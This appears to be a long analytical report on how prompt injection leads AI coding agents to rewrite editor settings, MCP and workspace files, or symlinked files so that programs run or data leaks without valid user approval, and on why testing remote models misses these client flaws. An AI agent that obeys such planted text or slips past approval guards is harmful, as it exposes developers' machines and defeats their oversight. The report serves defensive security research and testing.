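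The first, CVE-2025-62222, concerned new files. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) explains that an agent influenced by an attacker could change sensitive files such as `.vscode/settings.json` without the usual check, and that the fix makes the client guard new files the same way as modified ones. Cursor had fixed the same flaw in the summer.

The advisory also makes it less certain that VS Code 1.104 ended Rehberger's attack on Copilot. His attack could create the settings file in a project that had none, and the September guard apparently would not have blocked that step for another two months. VS Code's new warning about the auto-approval setting was still an obstacle to his particular payload, but a different setting in the same new file, such as one naming a program, would not have triggered it.

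GitHub suggested that users who couldn't update keep untrusted material out of the agent's context. This is hard to do when the agent is used to read other people's code and bug reports.

The other bypass, CVE-2025-62449, was a path traversal flaw, in which an attacker could write a path that led somewhere other than the location the client checked. Microsoft (2025) says it bypassed VS Code's "sensitive file protections" and credits Philip Tsukerman of the security company CyberArk. Microsoft scored the flaw 6.8 and recorded no exploitation. Within six weeks, Cursor and Microsoft had both published flaws in which the client interpreted a path differently from the operating system.

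### How ordinary editor settings can start programs

The vendors had already identified all the files in those cases as dangerous. In December 2025, Ari Marzouk, one of the researchers Microsoft had credited for the Copilot flaw, published a collection of attacks called IDEsaster (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing). Much of it concerned features that editors had long before they had agents.

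An editor runs other programs on the developer's behalf. It calls Git to show which lines have changed, and it may run PHP to check PHP code for mistakes. The editor's settings specify where to find these programs. In one of Marzouk's attacks, as The Hacker News describes it, a planted instruction leads the agent to change such a setting to point to a file containing the attacker's program. The editor then runs that program the next time it checks PHP code or calls Git.

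The agent doesn't ask to run a command in this attack, so the rules on terminal commands don't apply, and its own permissions don't change. It edits a project file, which most clients allow without a prompt, and the editor then acts on the change. Imperva had already shown that the PHP setting could do the same harm in Cursor when it came with a malicious repository. Marzouk's version also works in a harmless repository if the agent reads malicious content while working.

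The Hacker News lists Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code (an agent that runs inside an editor), the editor Zed, and Claude Code as affected by this attack. For Copilot it gives CVE-2025-53773, the number usually associated with Rehberger's auto-approval setting. That number therefore appears to cover two quite different settings in the same file, which may be why public accounts of the flaw are hard to reconcile.

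A second attack leaks data without running a program. Most of these configuration files are JSON, and a JSON file can specify a schema that describes the fields it may contain. Editors fetch the schema to underline mistakes. An agent under an attacker's influence reads a secret, then writes a JSON file that specifies a schema on the attacker's server, and the editor's request for that schema sends the secret to the attacker. Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains' agent Junie each received a CVE number for this flaw.

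The leak falls outside the definition of a configuration-trust flaw, because the JSON file controls neither which programs start nor which actions need approval. The leak matters here because the file can have any name and be in any folder, so no list of sensitive names would include it.

### What Marzouk's counts measure

Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws found over about six months, and 24 of them had CVE numbers. He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several attacks worked against "each and every AI IDE tested". According to the article, the products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

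The total of more than 30 flaws counts the same weakness once for each product, so there are fewer distinct weaknesses than the figure suggests. The Hacker News sorts its examples into three attacks, the third of which uses workspace files. Together, the three attacks account for 14 combinations of attack and product and 10 of the 24 CVEs. Some of the flaws leak data without running anything. The number of CVEs also depends on vendors' habits. Anthropic addressed the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning and no CVE, and the data leak has no CVE for Copilot or Kiro either.

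It is less clear how Marzouk chose his products. The Hacker News calls them popular but reports neither a selection rule nor the full number tested. Every product on his list failed, but that result is hard to extend to other products without knowing whether he tried all the well-known ones or started with those where he expected to succeed. Several of the products also share many of the features that the attacks use, because Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are built on VS Code's open-source code, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run as extensions inside it. Zed and JetBrains have their own code, so their presence on the list is better evidence that the problem goes beyond one family of editors.

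Marzouk attributed the pattern to makers of AI editors leaving the editor itself out of their threat models and treating its features as safe "because they've been there for years". By December this explanation was too sweeping, since Cursor had fixed the agent's access to `.vscode/settings.json` in the summer and Microsoft's September guard covered the whole `.vscode` folder. Both companies had considered the base editor once a researcher pointed to a particular file in it, but they had not looked for other files with the same effect, and one of these soon reopened the problem.

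### Workspace files that reopened the problem

VS Code lets a user open several folders together, such as the website and the server of one product, in what Microsoft calls a multi-root workspace. The editor stores the list of folders, and settings that apply to all of them, in a file whose name ends in `.code-workspace`. These settings work much like those in `.vscode/settings.json`, and the file can also define tasks.

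A guard written with `.vscode` in mind easily misses this file, because the file can be outside that folder, its name doesn't have to begin with a dot, and the user chooses everything before the extension. In September, none of the default patterns in Microsoft's guard obviously matched such a file inside the project.

Roo Code's makers were the first of three to disclose the gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58372* (5 September 2025) describes how the agent protected the `.vscode` folder but not workspace files. An attacker who could influence the agent's prompts could have it write tasks into those files, and the editor might run them when the user next opened the workspace. The attack worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval of file writes. Roo Code fixed the flaw in version 3.26.0.

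MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) describes CVE-2025-61590 as a bypass of CVE-2025-54130, a flaw in Cursor's editor settings that version 1.3.9 had fixed. Until version 1.7, an agent could still write equivalent settings into a workspace file if it could access one. The user didn't have to create one deliberately, because the editor automatically creates an untitled workspace file to hold the current session's folders and settings.

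GitHub scored this flaw 7.5 and judged that exploiting it required no action by the user. On the same day, it published the two flaws involving capital letters and judged that those did require user action, although all three start with a prompt injection.

Microsoft's fix for CVE-2025-64660 came last, in VS Code 1.106.2 on 20 November. The company's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits Marzouk and two other researchers. It describes an attacker who places a malicious file in a repository, and a user who trusts the file and asks Copilot for help. It doesn't mention workspace files or otherwise identify the malicious file. The link to workspace files comes from The Hacker News's account of Marzouk's work.

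Microsoft released its fix eleven weeks after Roo Code's public record, which named the file type. Microsoft may have known about the problem for much of that time through a private report, and a change to an editor with millions of users needs testing. Still, anyone who maintained a similar list could have read that record in September and checked their own.

The attacks on the three products required different amounts of user action. According to Roo Code's record, the attack works only if the user has enabled automatic writes and later reopens the workspace. The Hacker News says that agents commonly approve writes inside the workspace by default, and that an attack through settings can then succeed without the user reopening the workspace or doing anything else. The difference probably comes from what the attacker writes, since a changed setting can take effect at once, while a task may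 not run until the folder is opened.

Most vendors also concentrate on their own configuration, although one agent can alter the settings of another on the same machine.

### Links that made the approval prompt name the wrong file

By 2026, clients required approval for writes to more files, so it mattered more that the approval prompt named the right one. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding assistants could name one file and then write to another. The six were Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf.

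Wiz prepared a repository containing a symbolic link with the harmless-looking name `project_settings.json`. The link pointed to the file in the developer's home folder that lists which keys may be used to log in to the machine remotely over SSH. The repository's introductory text contained an instruction to add a line to `project_settings.json`. When the developer told the agent to set up the project, the agent followed that instruction and added the attacker's key to the list.

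The Hacker News notes that this lets the attacker in only if the machine accepts SSH connections from where the attacker is. In a second version, the link led to a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal, so the attacker needed no connection. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

In clients that asked for approval, the prompt named `project_settings.json`. Wiz's clearest example was Claude Code. In its reasoning, the model identified the file as a configuration file for zsh, a common terminal program, but the prompt mentioned only `project_settings.json`, so the developer deciding whether to allow the edit was not told what the file was.

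Some of the products requested approval too late or not at all. Amazon Q wrote the file and then offered an "Undo" button. The earlier CurXecute vulnerability in Cursor involved the same flaw.

The SSH file and the terminal's start-up file do not control the client, so they are not governing files. Most of Wiz's demonstrations are therefore closely related to configuration-trust flaws, but not examples of them. In one test of Claude Code, however, the link led to Claude Code's own settings. By approving one file, the user would have authorised the contents of a governing file without seeing its name.

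The responses varied widely:

| Product | Wiz's report | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May in language server 1.69.0, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May, CVE under consideration |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed in version 3.0, CVE-2026-50549 published on 5 June |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected as outside the threat model, though current versions warn about links |
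| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June, no fix announced |

Wiz calls the three fixes prompt, but Amazon took 83 days, Google 85 and Cursor 98. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek notes in *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, so Wiz's praise for how constructively Google handled the report deserves more caution than these figures do.

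Accounts of the Cursor flaw differ. Wiz describes a user who accepts an edit under the link's name, after which Cursor follows the link. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) describes a write with no approval. Before writing, Cursor tried to resolve the path to its real location to check that it was inside the workspace, but if it couldn't resolve the path, it used the path as given. An editor that can't resolve a path should stop and prompt the user, because an attacker may have caused the failure. According to The Hacker News, Cursor's advisory credits Wiz and a second group, Cato AI Labs, so INCIBE's record may describe the attack Cato found.

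Adversa AI had published a similar attack, called SymJack, in May, also against six agents. Its targets included GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, which Wiz had not tested. The Hacker News interprets the overlap as a sign that these tools share a design weakness, in which they follow links during ordinary file operations but show the original path in the approval prompt.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic closed Wiz's report within a day. It said the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session began and had then approved the edit, so what happened next fell "outside our current threat model". Wiz replied that a person cannot give meaningful consent when the prompt names a different file from the one that will change.

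Wiz is right about the second approval. A user who approves a prompt about `project_settings.json` has not given permission to change the SSH login file. Trusting the folder doesn't give that permission either, because the SSH login file is outside it.

Anthropic has a better case on severity. Adversa AI's TrustFall tests had shown that a trusted repository in Claude Code can already run a program by starting any MCP server it specifies, so a link adds little to what an attacker could do once the user trusts the repository. The link does help against a careful developer, who might check a repository for hooks and server commands, find none, and rely on the edit prompt to catch anything else. The argument also depends on how Claude Code treats trusted folders, and it would be weaker for a client that ignored a repository's commands.

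Wiz noted that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic wrote on 7 July that it had shipped this warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz filed its report, as part of its own hardening work. Yet Wiz lists a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42. If both companies are correct, the warning existed when Wiz ran its test but did not appear, and neither company explains why.

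Regardless of the dates, Anthropic had decided for its own reasons that users should see where a link leads. It disputes that the lack of such a warning is a vulnerability. That dispute affects whether the flaw gets a CVE number and whether customers hear of it, more than how the product should behave. Maor Dokhanian, the Wiz researcher whose work IT Brew covered, and his colleagues left open whether the behaviour is a vulnerability in principle, but observed that three of the six vendors had treated it as a flaw and fixed it.

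### Whether a list can ever be complete

These cases suggest a general problem with protected-file lists, which will always lag behind the editor's features. Each of an editor's many features may read its own file, and its developers keep adding more. Someone has to list every file that can start a program or loosen a permission, while an attacker needs to find only one that was missed.

Eight of the CVE records describe a way around a guard that the client already had, and their causes support this argument only in part:

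| CVE | Product | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor | Client misread the path (capitals) | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-61593 | Cursor command-line agent | Client misread the path (capitals) | After 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-62449 | Copilot Chat | Client misread the path (traversal) | 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor | Client misread the path (link) | 3.0 |
| CVE-2025-62222 | Copilot Chat | Guard did not cover new files | 0.32.5 |
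| CVE-2025-58372 | Roo Code | List lacked workspace files | 3.26.0 |
| CVE-2025-61590 | Cursor | List lacked workspace files | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-64660 | VS Code | List lacked workspace files | 1.106.2 |

Only the last three flaws were omissions from a list, all of the same type of file. In the first four, the client was mistaken about which file it was dealing with, so even a perfect list would not have helped. Vendors can fix that kind of error permanently, even as the editor gains features, by checking where a path really leads before applying any rule. The eight published flaws are a small and uneven sample that reflects what a handful of researchers thought to try.

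The omissions also do not fit the part of the argument about new features. VS Code has had multi-root workspaces since 2017, and the settings that name a PHP or Git program are not new either. The agent that could write to all these files was new. A vendor adding an agent to an editor can therefore do much of the work in one pass, by checking whether a project file can make any existing feature run a program. The evidence from 2025 suggests that vendors mostly dealt with files one at a time, as they were reported.

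A complete list of files that can start programs seems possible in principle for a single version of an editor with no extensions, because the vendor has the source code and can find every place where the editor launches a program. A broad pattern can also cover some files added later. For example, Microsoft's rule for dotfiles will cover a future feature that keeps its settings in a folder beginning with a dot, without anyone updating the list.

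Extensions are a more serious obstacle because anyone can publish one, it can define its own settings and read files of any name, and the editor's vendor may not know it exists. Two developers who use the same editor with different extensions would need different lists. The vendor's fixed list cannot cover both unless it is broad enough to include files that neither needs protected.

A broad list of protected files can also require too many approvals. The agent in the schema leak writes an ordinary JSON file, so a guard based on file names would have to require approval for edits to every JSON file in the project. Many JavaScript projects keep their list of libraries and their build commands in one such file, which an agent has good reason to edit several times a day. The developer would soon be approving those edits without reading them. File names can't distinguish the work the developer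 asked for from an attack when both involve the same file. Other designs avoid this problem by restricting what the agent's edits can cause, or by keeping settings that start programs out of its reach.

A protected-file list also blocks only edits made by the agent itself. The Hacker News reports that in June 2026 a worm called Miasma put configuration files for AI agents into a Microsoft Azure repository, so that its program ran as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. The attack did not require an agent to edit any files on the developer's machine, so even a complete list would not have stopped it.

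## Why remote model queries could not show these flaws

Whether an agent's edit gets past a client's guard depends on the client's version, the user's settings and sometimes whether the file system is case-sensitive. These are part of the editor state, which is everything local that determines what the client does, including open folders, stored approvals and extensions. Many security tests of AI models involve none of this state. In a remote model query, a tester sends a prompt to a model over a network and judges the reply. Such a test can show that planted text easily misleads a model, but it could not have shown that Copilot or Cursor had a configuration-trust flaw.

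### The model's request and the client's response

Suppose an agent reads a file that contains planted instructions. The attack succeeds only if the model requests the action the attacker wants and the client then lets it take effect without the user's authorisation. Let *p* be the chance that the model makes the request. Let *c* be 1 if the client lets the action take effect and 0 if it doesn't. The chance *h* that this one reading does harm is:

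*h* = *p* × *c*

A remote model query estimates *p*. The editor state determines *c*, and the test has no editor in it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester shows the same planted text to two models, 100 times each. Model X requests a change to the MCP configuration in 20 runs and Model Y in 5. An older version of the client writes the change and starts the new server at once (*c* = 1), while a newer version prompts the user first (*c* = 0).

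| Model | Requests seen in the remote query | Chance of harm with the older client | Chance of harm with the newer client |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Y | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The remote query distinguishes the two models but does not show which client the developer has. If the vendor fixes the client, the risk from this route disappears, but the test result for Model X stays at 20%. If the vendor keeps the old client and replaces Model X with Model Y, the result falls to 5%, but the flaw remains. If planted text then reached 50 developers once each, the chance that it would succeed against at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent.

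Collecting more replies doesn't help show whether a developer has the older or the newer client. Suppose someone considers the two equally likely. Neither client takes part in the test, so a reply from Model X has a 0.20 chance of containing the edit request in either case. A reply with the request therefore multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.20, or 1, and they are still 1 to 1 after a thousand replies.

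A client that shows an approval prompt first leaves the decision to the user, who may approve without reading. This can harm the user, but *c* is still 0 if the prompt was accurate, because the user authorised the change.

Attacks with several steps are even harder to test without a client. In the Copilot attack, the model had to request the edit to the settings file and then, after the client reported success, request a command. A tester with no client has to write that report and send it to the model as if a tool had produced it. The model may well then request the command, but the tester has assumed that the edit went through without an approval prompt, which the test was supposed to establish.

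The client also affects *p* because it supplies most of the prompt. In his investigation for GitHub, Michael Stepankin found that planted text could have more effect when it referred to other parts of the prompt. Querying the same model without the client's prompt may therefore give a different *p* from the one in the editor. Because VS Code requests the least random output from models, *p* is probably close to 0 or 1 for one exact prompt. A rate such as 20% would then mostly reflect differences between runs in wording, open files and earlier conversation.

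MCPoison has no *p*, because Cursor ran the changed command without involving a model. The flaw would be just as dangerous even if the model refused every planted instruction in a remote test.

### The state each flaw needed

The table below lists the local conditions for five of the flaws. The conditions for the capital-letter flaw come from GCVE (2025). In the multi-root flaw, an agent rewrites the settings of a workspace with several folders. Its conditions come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025), except for one from The Hacker News (2025), that the agent has automatic approval to write files.

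| Flaw | State required | Event that proves success | What a remote query would have returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's auto-approval setting | VS Code before the fixes of August and September 2025, with a project open and the agent able to write its settings file | A terminal command runs without an approval prompt although the user's own settings require one | A request to edit a settings file, or a refusal |
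| CurXecute | Cursor before 1.3.9, and outside text that reaches the agent | The program named in a new MCP entry starts before the user accepts the edit | A request to edit or create an MCP file, or a refusal |
| MCPoison | Cursor 1.2.4 or earlier, a stored approval, and a new command under the approved name | The new command runs when the project opens, without a new approval prompt | Nothing relevant |
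| Capital letters | Cursor 1.6.23 or earlier on a disk that ignores case | The real MCP configuration changes without an approval prompt | A request to write to an oddly capitalised path, or a refusal |
| Multi-root workspace | Cursor 1.6 or earlier, a workspace file within reach, and automatic approval of file writes | A program named in the changed workspace settings starts | A request to edit a workspace file, or a refusal |

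None of the requests in the last column proves a flaw. A developer who wants a new MCP server may ask the agent to add one, and the model will request the same edit to the same file. On most Linux disks, a write to `.Cursor/mcp.json` creates a new folder that Cursor would not normally read. Someone judging the replies could correctly flag the odd capitals as suspicious behavior by the model, but would still not know what the write did.

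To demonstrate CurXecute as SecurityWeek describes it, a researcher has to see the program start before the user has accepted or rejected the edit. A remote model query can't show this, because the model's reply is the same whether the client starts the program before the user's decision, after it, or never.

Even a tester with a running editor can miss a flaw by stopping too early. According to OSV, tasks that an agent in Roo Code wrote into a workspace file could run automatically when the user reopened the workspace. A tester who checked whether a new program had started right after the edit would have found none and might have called the client safe.

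### How the researchers worked

Johann Rehberger found the Copilot flaw after he saw edits written to disk without approval. He wrote on Embrace The Red that a security tester knows this is "probably not good". He then looked for project settings worth changing. He needed a running client to observe the edits, but he could have done much of the search for settings by reading.

Teams often change shared configuration, so Charikov and colleagues tested whether Cursor's approval process took account of changes after the first approval. They changed an approved entry and watched for a dialog, then later repeated the test on version 1.3 to check the fix, and none of this work required them to send a prompt to a model.

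Stepankin came closest to testing a model alone, because he could see exactly what the model received from VS Code and what it returned. He routed the traffic between VS Code and the model's service through a proxy, a program on his own machine that recorded the requests. A request he prints specifies GPT-4o as the model and limits the reply to 4,096 tokens, or pieces of text.

Stepankin then went through the tools that VS Code offered the model, looking for any that could run code or reveal confidential data. A VS Code tool can show the user a confirmation message before it runs. He looked for ways to get the model to do something malicious without triggering this message, and found three.

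The first way involved the tool for fetching web pages. VS Code skipped confirmation for sites on a list of trusted addresses that Microsoft had drawn up for a different feature. The client compared each address with a text pattern instead of breaking it into its parts, so an attacker's address could pass if it merely contained a trusted name. The second involved a simple browser for previewing local websites, which also opened outside websites without asking. The third was the edit to the MCP settings, which started a program before he could review the change.

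The first two are data leaks rather than configuration-trust flaws, but they show the same division between model and client. In each, the model returned an ordinary request to open an address. The request was dangerous because one tool checked addresses incorrectly and the other didn't require confirmation. VS Code now shows the developer a confirmation dialog before either tool opens an address for the first time, even if the model returns the same reply.

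The Stack also reported Stepankin's comparison of models. That comparison concerns *p*, and a careful remote test could have produced a similar result, but that test would not have revealed the faulty address check.

Ari Marzouk's work on the IDEsaster attacks also depended on observing the editor. According to Resilient Cyber, a security podcast and newsletter, his data-leak attacks still worked with change previews and approval controls switched on. A developer would expect a preview to hold back the agent's change until they had looked at it, but its failure to do so was visible only in the editor's behaviour.

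These accounts describe how the researchers found the flaws but don't rule out other ways of finding them. A researcher who found a flaw by reading code would still have good reason to demonstrate it in a running editor, because vendors normally try to reproduce a report before acting on it, as Microsoft did with Rehberger's. A running editor was therefore probably needed to discover a flaw less often than the published demonstrations suggest.

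### What garak and PyRIT record

Security teams often test models with automated scanners, such as the open-source garak, which send many hostile prompts and score the results. According to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, each probe looks for one type of weakness and may send thousands of prompts to a model. Modules called detectors then check the model's text output for failures. If a model requested a change to an MCP file, garak could record the request, but its result would not depend on which version of Cursor the developer had installed.

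A newer garak probe, Agent Breaker, attacks agents that can use tools. The tester describes the agent's purpose and tools in a file, or the probe queries the agent about its tools. A second model then analyzes each tool, writes attacks tailored to it and revises them after each failure, making up to five attempts per tool by default. According to garak's description, the whole process, including the check for success, takes place through conversation with the agent.

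Testing an agent goes further than testing a bare model, because the agent may have a real client that carries out its actions, but the evidence is still text. According to the detector's documentation, a judge model receives the name of the attacked tool, the supposed weakness, the attack prompt and the agent's answer, then assesses whether the attack worked, fully or in part. The judge could therefore count an agent's false claim to have changed a file as a success, and miss a real change that the agent didn't mention. The agent's answer is also poor evidence of whether the user saw an approval prompt, since the model can receive the same result from a successful edit whether the user approved it or the client never asked.

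PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for similar tests. Microsoft describes a basic sequence in which an attack takes a prompt, alters it if required, sends it to a target and scores the result. The target is often a language model, but can also be a web service or a storage account. A tester can imitate an indirect prompt injection by planting text in a storage account for another system to read later.

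PyRIT can also operate some finished products through a web browser. Microsoft's *Playwright Copilot Target* supports Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version of Copilot. Both are different products from GitHub Copilot, the coding agent in VS Code.

In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested the PyRIT toolkit on attacks against agents. It found that PyRIT can test what a model says about using a tool but cannot observe whether the agent used it or track the agent's internal state. It rated PyRIT's support at 80% for tests of an agent's replies and 40% for checks on the whole system, though these figures look like the evaluators' judgement rather than measurements. Connecting PyRIT to a code editor would take considerable engineering work.

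A companion article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), gives the example of an agent that answers "I will disable the firewall". PyRIT can score that sentence, but it doesn't check whether the agent tried to disable anything. The article recommends recording the agent's tool calls separately and comparing them with the model's response.

The evaluation is slightly out of date. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates PyRIT 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 to 4 September, and says that 1.0.0 added attack techniques from garak. More techniques would cover more of the ways to mislead a model, which would improve the estimate of *p*. PyRIT also accepts custom targets, so someone could write a target that operates an editor, along with a scorer that checks the disk. The evidence about *c* would then come from the editor and the disk.

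### Scanners that now run a coding agent

By May 2026, at least one scanner, the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, had gone further by including tests for coding agents. *Red-Teaming Codex CLI Agents with Promptfoo* (Vaughan, 20 May 2026) describes these tests. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* lists 13, including tests for planted instructions in a repository, writes outside the project folder, and changes to hooks and other automation. It tells testers to use them with a real coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex running in a prepared repository.

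Promptfoo can check more than the agent's final answer. It can inspect the commands the agent ran, compare a file's hash before and after the test, and check the disk directly for writes outside the project. It can also look for a canary, a made-up secret that the tester plants so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. It uses a language model's judgement only when these checks find nothing.

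Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* makes much the same distinction as the formula. It says that a test of a coding agent examines both the model's decisions and the boundaries its client is supposed to enforce, and that a good test should tell the two apart. An agent that offers to copy a password file has shown "unsafe willingness". The attack counts as verified by the agent's actions only if the agent runs the command or the secret turns up somewhere. The guide also advises using real files in tasks, because an agent may agree to open an archive that doesn't exist.

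A scanner such as Promptfoo could find some configuration-trust flaws, but only if a tester set it up to look for them. None of the 13 tests specifically checks whether an agent changes its own permissions or a client honours an old approval. The test for changes to automation could come close, because a tester can give it the path of a file that must stay the same. If that file were a project's `settings.json`, Promptfoo would detect an edit to it. The tester would still need to check whether the client then did something it should have asked about.

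The recommended set-up also excludes some of the relevant state. Promptfoo's example for Codex sets the approval policy to `never`, so Codex doesn't show approval prompts. This suits an automatic test with nobody present, but such a test cannot reveal that a prompt was missing. Promptfoo also advises using a fresh copy of the repository for each test, so that changes from one test don't affect the next. But in a test for MCPoison, the second run has to inherit an approval from the first.

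How closely a test resembles a developer's set-up depends on which connection the tester chooses. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex SDK* describes a connection that runs Codex with a stated working folder, sandbox and approval policy, and can record its commands and file operations. Another connection is named after the Codex desktop app, but Promptfoo explains that it starts a new Codex process and does not attach to a running app. With the default settings in Promptfoo's *Claude Agent SDK*, Claude runs in a temporary folder with no tools and cannot read or write files. A tester who kept those defaults would learn little more than from querying the model.

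These connections run agents outside a graphical editor. The flaws in Copilot and Cursor involved editor features, such as reloading settings as soon as they change and loading project configuration when a folder opens. AgentV's *Coding Agents* lists VS Code with Copilot as a target, but AgentV measures how well agents do their work and is not a security scanner. A tester could use such a connection to run an attack in the editor, and would have to add checks for what happened on the machine.

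### Reading the code instead of running the editor

Finding these flaws may not have required a working editor. Rehberger wrote that design flaws like Copilot's "should be easily caught during threat modeling", which means examining a design, usually before anyone attacks it, to work out what an attacker could do and which steps the design would block.

Anyone who knew that Copilot's agent could edit project settings, and that one of those settings turned off approval prompts, could have predicted the attack without installing anything. Similarly, anyone with access to Cursor's code could have spotted the MCPoison flaw by seeing that Cursor compared only the name of an entry. Outsiders can sometimes read such code too. One user did so and worked out how Cursor's command-line tool identifies an approved server.

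Documentation alone is less reliable, since it describes what a product should do. Someone who read that VS Code asked for confirmation before fetching a page from an untrusted site would have had no reason to suspect the faulty address check, which the source code would have revealed. Reading code can also miss flaws, because parts of a product may not be public and one person may not notice how two distant parts interact. The capital-letter flaw came from a mismatch between Cursor's comparison and the operating system's rules, which aren't in Cursor's code. Lakera advises security teams to simulate attacks on editors and measure what happens, which would catch such mismatches that a reader overlooked.

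Such flaws could therefore be found without a working editor, repository and machine, by reading the client's code. This does not weaken the case against remote model queries, because someone who reads that code is examining the client. A tester could also paste the code into a prompt and ask a model to look for faults. The model might correctly identify a flaw, but the evidence would come from the code in the prompt, not from how the model responds to planted instructions.

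### Testing on a virtual machine

The client can also run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, instead of directly on a developer's own computer. The virtual machine can hold an editor, a test repository and any stored approvals. GitHub recommends two similar arrangements to protect ordinary users. Developer Containers run the agent's tools inside an isolated container on the user's machine, and Codespaces provides a virtual machine in the cloud. The same isolation protects testers, because a hostile program can damage only the test environment.

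The word "remote" in "remote model query" can be misleading, because a test over a network can reveal a configuration-trust flaw if it reaches a client and the tester can see what the client does. With Codespaces, for example, the tester and the client may be thousands of miles apart.

However, the substitute has to reproduce the relevant state. A test of Cursor 1.6 on an ordinary Linux virtual machine would have missed the capital-letter flaw, although the same version was vulnerable on a typical Mac. A tester who creates a new virtual machine for every run would also miss MCPoison, for the same reason as a tester who always starts with a fresh copy of the repository.

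### What remote queries are good for

Remote queries are useful because four of the five attacks in the table fail if the model ignores the planted text. A developer waiting for a vendor's fix can't change *c*, but may be able to choose a model with a lower *p*. A more resistant model also helps against undiscovered flaws and against attacks that need no flaw in the client, such as getting the agent to put a bad key in an ordinary source file.

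Copying the client's real prompt would improve the estimate. A tester could capture a full request through a proxy, as Stepankin did, and send it to several models with the same tools and planted text. The tester would need an editor once to obtain the request, and could then run thousands of trials cheaply. For attacks with several steps, the tester would also need to capture the client's real response to each tool call.

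Even if a model refuses in all 100 independent trials, its true rate of compliance could be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Attackers can also try wording that the tester did not think of. A measured rate of zero is evidence that *p* is low for the attacks tested, but it doesn't justify leaving *c* at 1.

A tester cannot establish whether a client has a configuration-trust flaw from a model's replies to planted instructions, however many replies they collect. They need evidence about the client itself, either from its code or from watching it run in the state the flaw requires. The client can run on a virtual machine, the tester can work remotely, and testing for flaws such as MCPoison doesn't require a model.

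## What controlled tests across editors measured

In September 2025, three studies each tested attacks on several coding agents. Most earlier reports had demonstrated one flaw in one product. The best-known result, a success rate of 41% to 84%, comes from a test in which the researchers had switched off approval prompts. That rate measures how often agents obeyed planted text. The other two studies provide more evidence about what the client let the agent do without the user's permission.

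### Nine pairs of agent and editor

For *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu and colleagues copied a popular MCP server, altered its installation instructions and asked each agent to install it. Following those instructions, the agent wrote an MCP entry that started the attacker's program first and the genuine server second, so the server worked and the user saw no error. The researchers describe one demonstration in full, run on a MacBook Air in an isolated network. When the user restarted the editor, the attacker's program ran and then contacted a machine the researchers controlled.

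They repeated the attack on nine pairs of agent and editor, including Trae from ByteDance and Lingma from Alibaba:

| Agent and editor | Model | Approvals needed, auto-approval off | Approvals needed, auto-approval on | User can see the start-up command | Attacker's command ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline in VS Code | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Copilot in VS Code | Claude 4 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
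| Copilot in JetBrains | Claude 4 | 4 | Not offered | No | Yes |
| Augment in JetBrains | Claude 4 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Cursor | Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Trae | Doubao Seed 1.6 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Windsurf | Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Lingma | Qwen3 | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Zed | Claude 4 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

The study does not report how many times each test was repeated. A "Yes" in the last column may therefore rest on a single success, which would show that a client can let the attack through but not how often it would. The tables list models but not editor versions.

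The two approval columns mostly measure the client's approval gate. Copilot with Claude 4 needed one approval in VS Code and four in JetBrains. The model was the same, so the difference probably comes from the client. The researchers also checked seven safeguards in each product. In Cline, six of the seven were the same with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The exception was how much of a retrieved web page the user could see.

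More approvals don't necessarily mean more protection. Only one of Cline's four had anything to do with the malicious instruction, and the others covered ordinary steps of the installation. Some products also asked the user to approve a summary, such as installing a package and editing `mcp.json`, without showing what the agent would write there. Whether the user can see the start-up command is purely a property of the client. Most of the products hid it, and Cursor and Trae kept it in secondary menus. (The paper's text mentions only those two, while its table adds Lingma.)

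The agent could write the entry with a terminal command in all nine pairs and with its file-editing tool in six. It could therefore still have written the entry in every pair if only the editing tool had been guarded.

The last column depends on both whether the agent followed the instructions and whether the client's gate let the result run. Cursor's "No" does not prove that its gate is sound. The researchers think Cursor refused the entry because the entry chained two commands, and they warn that Cursor's other configuration files remained open to the same approach. CurXecute, whose entry held a single command, worked in Cursor the same summer.

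The agent often left out a command without comment if it looked out of place in the instructions, but kept a command that seemed to belong to the product. The study doesn't report how often either happened.

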